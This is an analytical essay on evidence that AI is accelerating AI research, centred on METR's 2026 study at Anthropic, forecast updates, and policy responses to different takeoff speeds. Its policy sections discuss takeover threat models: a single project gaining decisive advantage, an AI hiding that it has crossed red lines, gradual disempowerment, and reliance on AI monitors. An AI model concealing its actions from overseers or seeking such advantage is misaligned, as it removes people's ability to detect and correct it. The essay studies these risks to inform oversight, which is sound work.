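In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead of a few months could be enough to gain such an advantage if progress sped up. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even without a sudden jump, he put the chance of a single project becoming able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

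Kokotajlo's argument started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries, but if progress is 10 times as fast, the equivalent lead is only three years, and if it is 100 times as fast, about four months.

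He thought a company could keep such a lead because it can use everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Spies and careless employees would not become 100 times as effective just because AI research did, and investors already tolerate years of losses. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. That example can also support the other side, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for those four years and did not take over the world.

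In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later identified a more basic problem, which was that he had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. A company with 100 secret discoveries is one year ahead if its rivals make 100 discoveries a year. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rivals make 1,000 a year, and the same secrets keep the company ahead for only about five weeks.

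Let k be the factor by which progress speeds up, and L the length of the lead, in years, before the speedup. If a thirty-year lead was once enough, the lead now needed is 30/k years. If the company's stock of secrets stays the same, its lead shrinks to L/k years. It then has enough only if

L/k > 30/k, which means L > 30.

The speedup cancels out, so a decisive lead is as hard to get as before. The result is different if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself and accelerates by its own efforts. Kokotajlo compares such projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the time between them stays at three seconds. A decisive lead then requires L > 30/k, so at k = 50 a lead of about seven months is enough.

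The dispute therefore depends on where the leader's progress comes from, which is also the point Hanson and Yudkowsky reached in 2008. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, 90 per cent of that progress comes from public discoveries, and the lead shrinks dramatically when measured in time even though it grows a little when measured in ideas. Kokotajlo conceded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

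One reader suggested that AI research might speed up far more than the human channels through which secrets escape. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier accelerations, but was unsure that it would outweigh the shrinkage. Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate depended on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. If so, the original argument regains some force, because the lead in ideas can keep growing. Kokotajlo thought this might be a better model but had no data to test it.

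Rivals could also pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control through lobbying and other political influence, which AI would make much more effective.

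The public gap of early 2026, less than three and a half months, would be slightly too short even with progress 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. How that gap changes as AI progress speeds up would be much more informative than its size today. If the leader is four points ahead while the field gains 14 points a year, its lead is 3.4 months. If the pace then doubles to 28 points a year and the leader is still four points ahead, its lead falls to 1.7 months, which supports Hanson's expectation that projects share most of their progress. A gap of eight points would keep the lead at 3.4 months and suggest that each project is relying mainly on its own discoveries. If the gap grew well beyond eight points and stayed there through several releases, one project would be pulling away, as Yudkowsky predicted. Somebody outside the companies would need the scores of their best internal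 models to apply this test.

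## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR obtained scores of that kind from Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development there. Until then, outsiders had relied mostly on public models, what the companies chose to publish, and experiments with programmers outside those companies.

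### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and what might stop it. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, code volume and its spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive to share.

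The central measurement is METR's comparison of how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR's chart, reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, shows scores rising by about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 after it. METR estimates that the rate increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

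The result depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate could also explain the results from the public models alone. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible. They also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

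METR's overall judgement is less precise than its statistical interval. Most project staff think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and they still disagree.

Because improvements usually become harder to find and progress depends on ever larger training runs, METR reasoned that a marked acceleration would probably require a large increase in some other input. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that guess means AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without that contribution Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR thinks other causes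 probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speedup began.

People still direct the research. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would halt progress within the next twelve months. However, METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

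### How firm the doubling is

Calculating an AECI score requires estimating how difficult each benchmark is, which can reasonably be done in more than one way. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's alternative methods gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

The estimated speedup depends on the old rate as much as the new one. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate were 20 points a year instead of 15, the new rate of 29 would be a speedup of only 1.45 times.

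Epoch's index, which covers models that outsiders can test, shows a smaller change. Its best score has risen by about 18 points a year since August 2025, up from an earlier trend of 14 but far from double. Both indices could be right if the companies are keeping more of their best work private.

Part of the year's gain could also be a one-off jump at Mythos Preview. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways with help from Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well, but this was an informal exercise based on only a few data points.

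AECI consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much AI has improved at other tasks. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

Outsiders can't weigh these possibilities properly because Anthropic redacted METR's report, as it had the right to do. METR submitted about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the evidence for its claim about training compute. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development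 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Anthropic has mixed incentives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like evidence of rapid progress. But an admission that AI was already doubling the pace of research would invite regulation and raise questions about the company's own safety commitments. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models.

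Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private analysis. In a document released in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that document, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's main indicators.

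METR's staff agreed with Anthropic, in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, they also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development.

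In its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi, but still did not claim a doubling. When METR published its findings, McCandlish said many matched his own and promised that Anthropic would release an analysis of its own pace within weeks.

### What AI does for individual researchers

If AI has sped up a whole company, it should also have made the people there more productive. The best way to measure this is a randomised experiment. In METR's first one, run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI than on tasks where they weren't (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

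METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Each programmer described a task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether AI was allowed. The ten who had taken part in the first study were now 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers were 4 per cent faster. Both intervals include zero, ranging from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower for the first group and from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower for the newcomers.

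METR has little confidence in these numbers because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were increasingly missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR believes AI was already helping programmers more than the results indicate, but can't say by how much.

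The slowdown METR found in early 2025 is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, because the models were much less capable and the programmers were maintaining large projects they already knew well. METR also found that programmers' own estimates of their speedup could be quite unreliable, so the study is still useful as a warning about self-reports.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and making individual employees faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

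METR was just as critical of a survey whose results suggested the opposite. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

METR (2026) ran a more careful survey, asking people how much AI had changed the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. One would expect this difference between speed and value if AI mostly speeds up work that people would otherwise have skipped or kept short.

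Code volume is another indicator that doesn't rely on opinion. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher's total output had more than doubled because of coding agents alone. A simple model illustrates the reasoning. Suppose research output grows with the amount of code raised to the power a, where a reflects how important code is to research. Then eight times the code gives

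8^(1/3) = 2 times the output if a is one third, and 8^(1/2) ≈ 2.8 times if a is one half.

The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the assumption that a line of code is as useful now as it was before AI. If half of today's lines are padding, the useful increase is fourfold, and the gain with a = 1/3 drops to about 1.6. Kwa says others at METR disagree with him. Another reason for caution is the earlier finding that AI raised coding activity across the software industry far more than it raised releases.

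These measures of individual productivity are compatible with METR's estimate for the company, because a company's progress also depends on chips. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power λ = 0.4 when the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. AI would then have to make researchers about 3.8 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. If it made them 12 times as productive, progress would be 2.7 times as fast, which is near the top of METR's range.

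### Short tasks and poor judgement

Sceptics also cite data from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares popular forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. METR measures its time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark, while everyday research is messier. Naam finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete in OpenAI's own work with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

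Naam's comparison undermines the assumption that a model with a time horizon of several days can replace a researcher for that long. But it includes hardly any Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. An assistant can also speed up research without working alone for days. If it turns a two-hour job into a ten-minute one many times a day, a researcher can try more ideas. The measured task length may also rise slowly because staff give a better model harder work.

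METR has since tried to test less tidy work. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which contains new evaluations of public models on skills used in AI research. They warned that those skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account of the evaluations in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

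Designing a useful evaluation is close to what a senior AI researcher does, so this failure matters more than failing another coding problem. AI could still be doubling the pace of research, because people can supply the judgement while AI does the rest. But if judgement takes up 20 per cent of the human work in research, research can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does all the rest instantly. Going faster than that depends on whether AI companies can train AI to exercise judgement without an automatic way to mark it.

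The economic objection is that even a much larger research effort may only compensate for ideas becoming harder to find. METR initially expected something similar, but the scores it saw did not fit that expectation, at least for one year. The objection is stronger for the coming years, because a company can make the easiest improvements first and AI may have helped it make them faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model that separates how AI speeds up AI research from whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

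### Why a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1

In the earlier equation for software progress, if λ is 0.5 and AI quadruples effective research labour, the growth rate doubles at once, whatever the value of β. Since r is λ/β, r can't be calculated from a single doubling.

In two hypothetical companies, AI has just taken over all the research and doubled the pace. Both have a λ of 0.5, but the difficulty of finding improvements rises slowly in Company A (β = 0.25) and quickly in Company B (β = 1). The table shows each company's pace as a multiple of its pace before AI.

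| | r | Pace at the start | After one doubling of software | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Company B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

An auditor visiting both companies on the first day would find the same doubling. Only later measurements would show which company was heading for an intelligence explosion and which was about to lose its advantage.

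Anthropic's case is more complicated because people still do part of the work. As AI takes over more of it, the remaining human work holds research back less, so research can speed up even if r is well below 1. An observer might see the pace rise for several years and conclude that the feedback loop was self-sustaining, even though the whole increase came from handing tasks to AI. This source of acceleration ends once AI does all the work.

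METR's data can't yet establish whether the pace is still rising. Suppose AECI has grown at a constant 29 points a year since October 2025, or that its growth rate has instead risen steadily from 15 points a year to 43. Both paths gain 29 points by October 2026. Halfway through the year they differ by only 3.5 points, which is within the possible error on a single model's score. If each pattern continued, the constant path would gain another 14.5 points by April 2027 and the accelerating one 25. A second assessment that spring could therefore reveal much more about the trend than a closer look at last year's scores.

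To estimate r, evaluators would also need to measure software separately from computing power, because AECI rises when a company trains a larger model with the same methods. Each quarter, they could record how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of ability, then compare the decline with the growth in total research effort to date, including work by AI agents. If cumulative effort doubled while the computing power needed fell to about a third, software efficiency would have doubled roughly one and a half times, so r would be about 1.5. If the computing power needed fell only to 70 per cent, r would be about 0.5. The estimate would have to stay above 1 over several doublings of effort, and evaluators would have to allow for any growth in the chips available for experiments.

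OpenAI has suggested another measure to track over time, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity changes gradually, and tracking it doesn't require anyone to write ever harder exams. But it also improves with larger training runs and doesn't capture what a model learns in later training, so it could supplement the other measurements but not replace them.

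### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier and that its methods had improved (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The forecasters had grown uneasy about relying on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its programmers. They therefore added a method that extrapolates the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers.

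Less than three months later, they moved their forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's findings to mean that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its old level. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given such AI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

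The group reached the new date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The group also reran its own model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up AI development 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027, but it was later when they also had to match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

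The agreement between the routes is less impressive than it seems, because several depend on Anthropic's data or on self-reports, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic. The filtered model also assumes a total speedup of 1.7, although METR would not be surprised by one of 1.3. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of that smaller speedup, its contribution would be about 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to thezvi.

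The group's most aggressive model had also given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. Someone who fully trusted that model and thought METR's findings ten times as likely if the speedup was real should now put the probability of the speedup at only 29 per cent. The findings would have to be more than 24 times as likely to raise that probability above one half. The forecasters could reasonably reply that they never trusted the model that much. They have looked for what the model got wrong but have not reached a firm conclusion, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

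Naam thinks the mistake is more basic, because the forecasts start from benchmarks that overstate what AI can do in real research. Davidson's doubts are more about what happens after full automation. thezvi, by contrast, changed his views only slightly after METR's report because he already expected rapid acceleration. He thinks anyone who needed a large revision had misjudged the earlier evidence.

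Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That judgement is about the present, so better access to Anthropic's data could settle it. The forecast for 2027 will be harder to check because it assumes that no company slows down substantially, and the forecasters are urging companies to slow down.

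## What policy each type of scenario calls for

Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters want companies to slow down because they expect AI progress to accelerate sharply. Someone who expects steady improvement has much less reason to want a slowdown, while someone who expects one project to leap far ahead may doubt that a slowdown is enough. The right policy depends on how soon rules have to be ready and who can act. An instrument that works well when progress is gradual, such as a lawsuit, may be useless when progress is fast.

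### Steady improvement

If AI keeps improving at about its past rate, governments can mostly write rules as harms appear and revise the ones that work badly. Existing authorities would do much of this, because a medical regulator knows more about diagnostic errors than a new AI agency would, and a financial regulator knows more about lending. Courts can decide who pays for damage, and parliaments can close the gaps in the law that those cases expose.

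*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes three pressures that usually lead companies to make their products safe: customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, companies fear lawsuits and damaged reputations, and regulators step in where customers can't judge the danger. These pressures probably explain why drug companies don't routinely skimp on safety to reach the market first. AI companies face weaker pressures, because buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Under steady improvement, governments have time to strengthen these pressures, for example by requiring companies to publish test results and by settling who is liable when an AI agent causes damage.

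The law would still lag behind. If a lawsuit takes three years and Epoch's index rises by 15 points a year, the best models by the time of the judgment would be 45 points ahead of the one in the case. That is more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The judgment would remain useful if newer models cause the same sort of harm, such as biased lending, but it would be much less useful if they can do something new.

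In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a water company that keeps working backups of its control software is better protected against hackers, whichever AI model they use. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection, research on AI's actual risks and more technical expertise in government. They are wary of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, since that concentrates power and makes everyone depend on a few companies' safeguards.

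However, resilience takes time to build. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Health agencies might keep up if AI kept improving at its past rate, but if it improved four times as fast, nobody could build vaccine factories four times as fast.

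Labour policy can also adjust in stages. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income and are taxed at 30 per cent, while the other 40 per cent goes to owners of capital, who pay 15 per cent. The government collects 24 per cent of national income. If AI gradually reduces the share of wages to 40 per cent, revenue drops to 21 per cent, and raising the tax on capital income to 20 per cent brings it back to 24 per cent. A parliament with ten years to make this change wouldn't need emergency measures.

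But workers' share of revenue falls from three-quarters to half in this example, so the state depends less on them even though its budget is sound. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) worry about a broad process of this kind, which they call gradual disempowerment. AI replaces people in jobs and economic decisions, shapes more of their culture and runs more of their government. Institutions that no longer need people slowly stop serving them, without anyone seizing power, until the change is effectively irreversible. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes another slow route to catastrophe, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate and weaken a society's resilience until the society collapses.

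Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both accounts feedback loops only make things worse and societies move towards disaster with little opposition. He expects people to organise and resist, perhaps long before AI reaches the level they fear, because people act on what they believe is coming. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to. Jedlička calls an upheaval triggered by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity", and thinks it could be as disruptive as the technology.

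American politics gives Jedlička's objection some support. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the voter backlash in the November 2026 elections. But resistance works only while people have bargaining power, which Kulveit and colleagues fear will keep shrinking. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that a society would drift into powerlessness unopposed, but no reason to think that the opposition would win if it started late.

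Under steady improvement, most rules can therefore wait for evidence, but rules that protect people's ability to object can't. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira interviews Stephen Casper, a policy researcher who considers gradual disempowerment the most likely way for things to go wrong. Casper wants taxes and regulation to keep the leading AI companies in check. He even opposes research on making superintelligent AI follow its creators' goals, presumably because obedient AI would give those creators more power. By the same reasoning, strict licensing could backfire in this scenario because it may leave a few companies in control of the market.

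### Discontinuous takeoff

A sudden jump would remove the feedback that makes gradual regulation possible. Askell and colleagues argue that a company whose AI was suddenly years ahead could gain more by undermining competitors or seizing resources than by pleasing its customers, so market pressure would do little to restrain it. Liability would fail too, because a court can punish a company for an accident only if the legal system still works afterward, the law has kept up with the technology, and somebody can enforce the judgment.

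Liability can be too weak even after a smaller disaster, because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, a fiftieth of that. Compulsory insurance would hardly help, since no insurer could pay $50 trillion either.

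Askell and colleagues conclude that measures taken in advance, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may be more effective if progress jumps. Yet their own analysis suggests that self-regulation would be hard to sustain. Companies cooperate more readily on safety when they trust one another, when breaking an agreement brings little advantage, and when a company that keeps its word loses little if others don't. The prospect of a decisive jump greatly increases both the gain from breaking an agreement and the risk of keeping it. Askell and colleagues add in a footnote that liability and regulation may also be too slow if progress is continuous but rapid. Companies would then have few chances to reward or punish one another, which makes cooperation less attractive.

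Outside rules would have to be in force within the project before the jump. They could require developers to keep powerful systems on isolated networks, test them before using them internally, and give named people the authority to shut them down. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, recommends "red lines", dangerous behaviours that trigger a planned response, such as reporting to the government or switching off the model. In a foom that lasted a weekend, nobody would have time to decide who was in charge. If the AI could hide what it was doing, as Yudkowsky fears, people might never see it cross a red line.

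MIRI therefore wants governments to stop development before it reaches the dangerous range, because humanity might not recover from the first serious failure. Its researchers favour building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI work internationally, and then using it for a coordinated halt. Under the agreement they propose, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, banned some research and tracked AI chips to check compliance. Countries would introduce the agreement in stages, and people could keep using existing AI.

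MIRI's researchers acknowledge substantial drawbacks. Everyone would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections could expose secrets. The powers needed for enforcement could also help authoritarian governments, though the researchers think the present course carries a greater risk of that. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports such restraint in principle, but says the hard questions are whether it is feasible and desirable in practice, particularly between countries.

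Another objection is that the next breakthrough may not need a huge data centre. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal for a slower transition, expects researchers to publish a method for producing superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would make it a crime to spread such knowledge. One of the plan's writers replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the companies' safety claims. Another participant asked what would stop the American and Chinese governments from secretly using the method once both knew it.

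Inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips. This is a serious problem for the case for a halt, because the people who most expect a sudden algorithmic jump have the most reason to control research as well as chips. Governments would also have to agree to the halt while progress still looked ordinary, since there might be no clear evidence of a jump before it happened.

### Intermediate transition

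If progress accelerates over months or a few years, governments get some warning, but probably not enough to pass laws in time if they start only when the warning comes. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that r, the returns to research, was between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months, which is how long it took to pass a single law in the earlier example of response times. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers would have to comply with such measures.

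They prioritise visibility into companies' automated research. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they supervise AI systems used internally, and what has gone wrong. They would also disclose how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour, to help outsiders estimate r. Governments could go further and place independent inspectors inside the companies, as American nuclear regulators do at power stations.

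Infobae reports that Christiano, too, complained that the companies hold the key information. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges them to publish more of it, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail. But publishing methods could speed up rivals, so confidential reports to a regulator seem better for the most sensitive information.

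Chan and colleagues also want ways to steer and constrain the acceleration, because visibility is of little use unless someone can act on it. A government could let a company continue only if the company monitored its automated research properly, or it could limit how much capability could rise in a given period. Officials, companies and data-centre operators could work out how to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down everything else. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

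The remaining priority is to prepare society for the effects. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They also suggest that governments use AI to respond faster, and that citizens get access to AI systems that help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Some of these safeguards take years to establish, so a government that waited for proof of acceleration would start too late.

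Amodei's proposal for pacing overlaps with much of this. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) summarises it as independent evaluators working inside companies, capability thresholds and a path to shared standards. thezvi reports that Amodei set out a five-part vision for legislation in a second essay in November, and that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. These evaluators could continuously repeat METR's work at Anthropic and notice if the pace was still rising.

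Setting a limit on the pace itself is much harder. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* discusses a plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control with the help of AI monitors. The plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Part of the difficulty is measurement error. A cap of 15 points a year on an index like Epoch's allows 3.75 points a quarter, but a single model's score can be wrong by about four points. A company moving at twice the cap would gain 7.5 points in a quarter, and the extra 3.75 might be noise. A regulator would need at least half a year of scores to be reasonably confident that the company had exceeded the cap. A company moving at 60 points a year would be easier to detect, because it would gain 15 points in a quarter.

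DeepMind's safety plan, which relies on learning from each system before building a much stronger one, suggests a more practical limit. DeepMind also wants safeguards that it could introduce quickly if progress sped up. A regulator could require every company to spend two months testing each system before building one more than five points better. At 15 points a year, a company takes four months to gain five points, so the rule wouldn't slow it down. At 60 points a year, it takes only one month, so it would have to wait for the tests, and its pace would fall to 30 points a year. But if the next system unexpectedly came out 30 points better, the company would have skipped five rounds of testing.

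Companies are somewhat willing to slow down voluntarily. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), this willingness may not last, because each week that a company waits, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez, outside testers then told the company they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

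The small number of leading developers should make an agreement easier. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, guesses that fewer than ten people, most of them heads of AI companies or countries, could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed to it. He adds that company heads don't want to hear the argument for slowing down unilaterally.

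Christiano thinks that companies should probably slow down now so that they can also do so later, when it matters most. thezvi summarises his proposal as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. Christiano worries that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, someone would steal the model or the methods behind it. A company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for three months will still be three months ahead if its model stays secret, but it will lose its lead immediately if the rival steals the model on the first day.

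Supervision will also get harder. BetaKit reports that Christiano predicts people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI. That is another reason to set up inspections while people can still understand most of what they inspect. In his third lecture, Christiano called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Most of these measures would also be useful if the acceleration stalled, but the case for an immediate pause depends much more on his view that the danger is close.

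### A verified slowdown

Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes an international programme to slow AI development. The forecasters call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, AI starts on course for superintelligence in 2030, but American and Chinese decisions delay that to 2040. One of the plan's writers wanted the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

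Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how countries that don't trust each other could keep such a deal. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They would then find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for giant data centres, which are easy to see. Nearly all chips would go to licensed data centres, where each side could use auditors and monitoring equipment to check what the other was doing. The forecasters expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and estimate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

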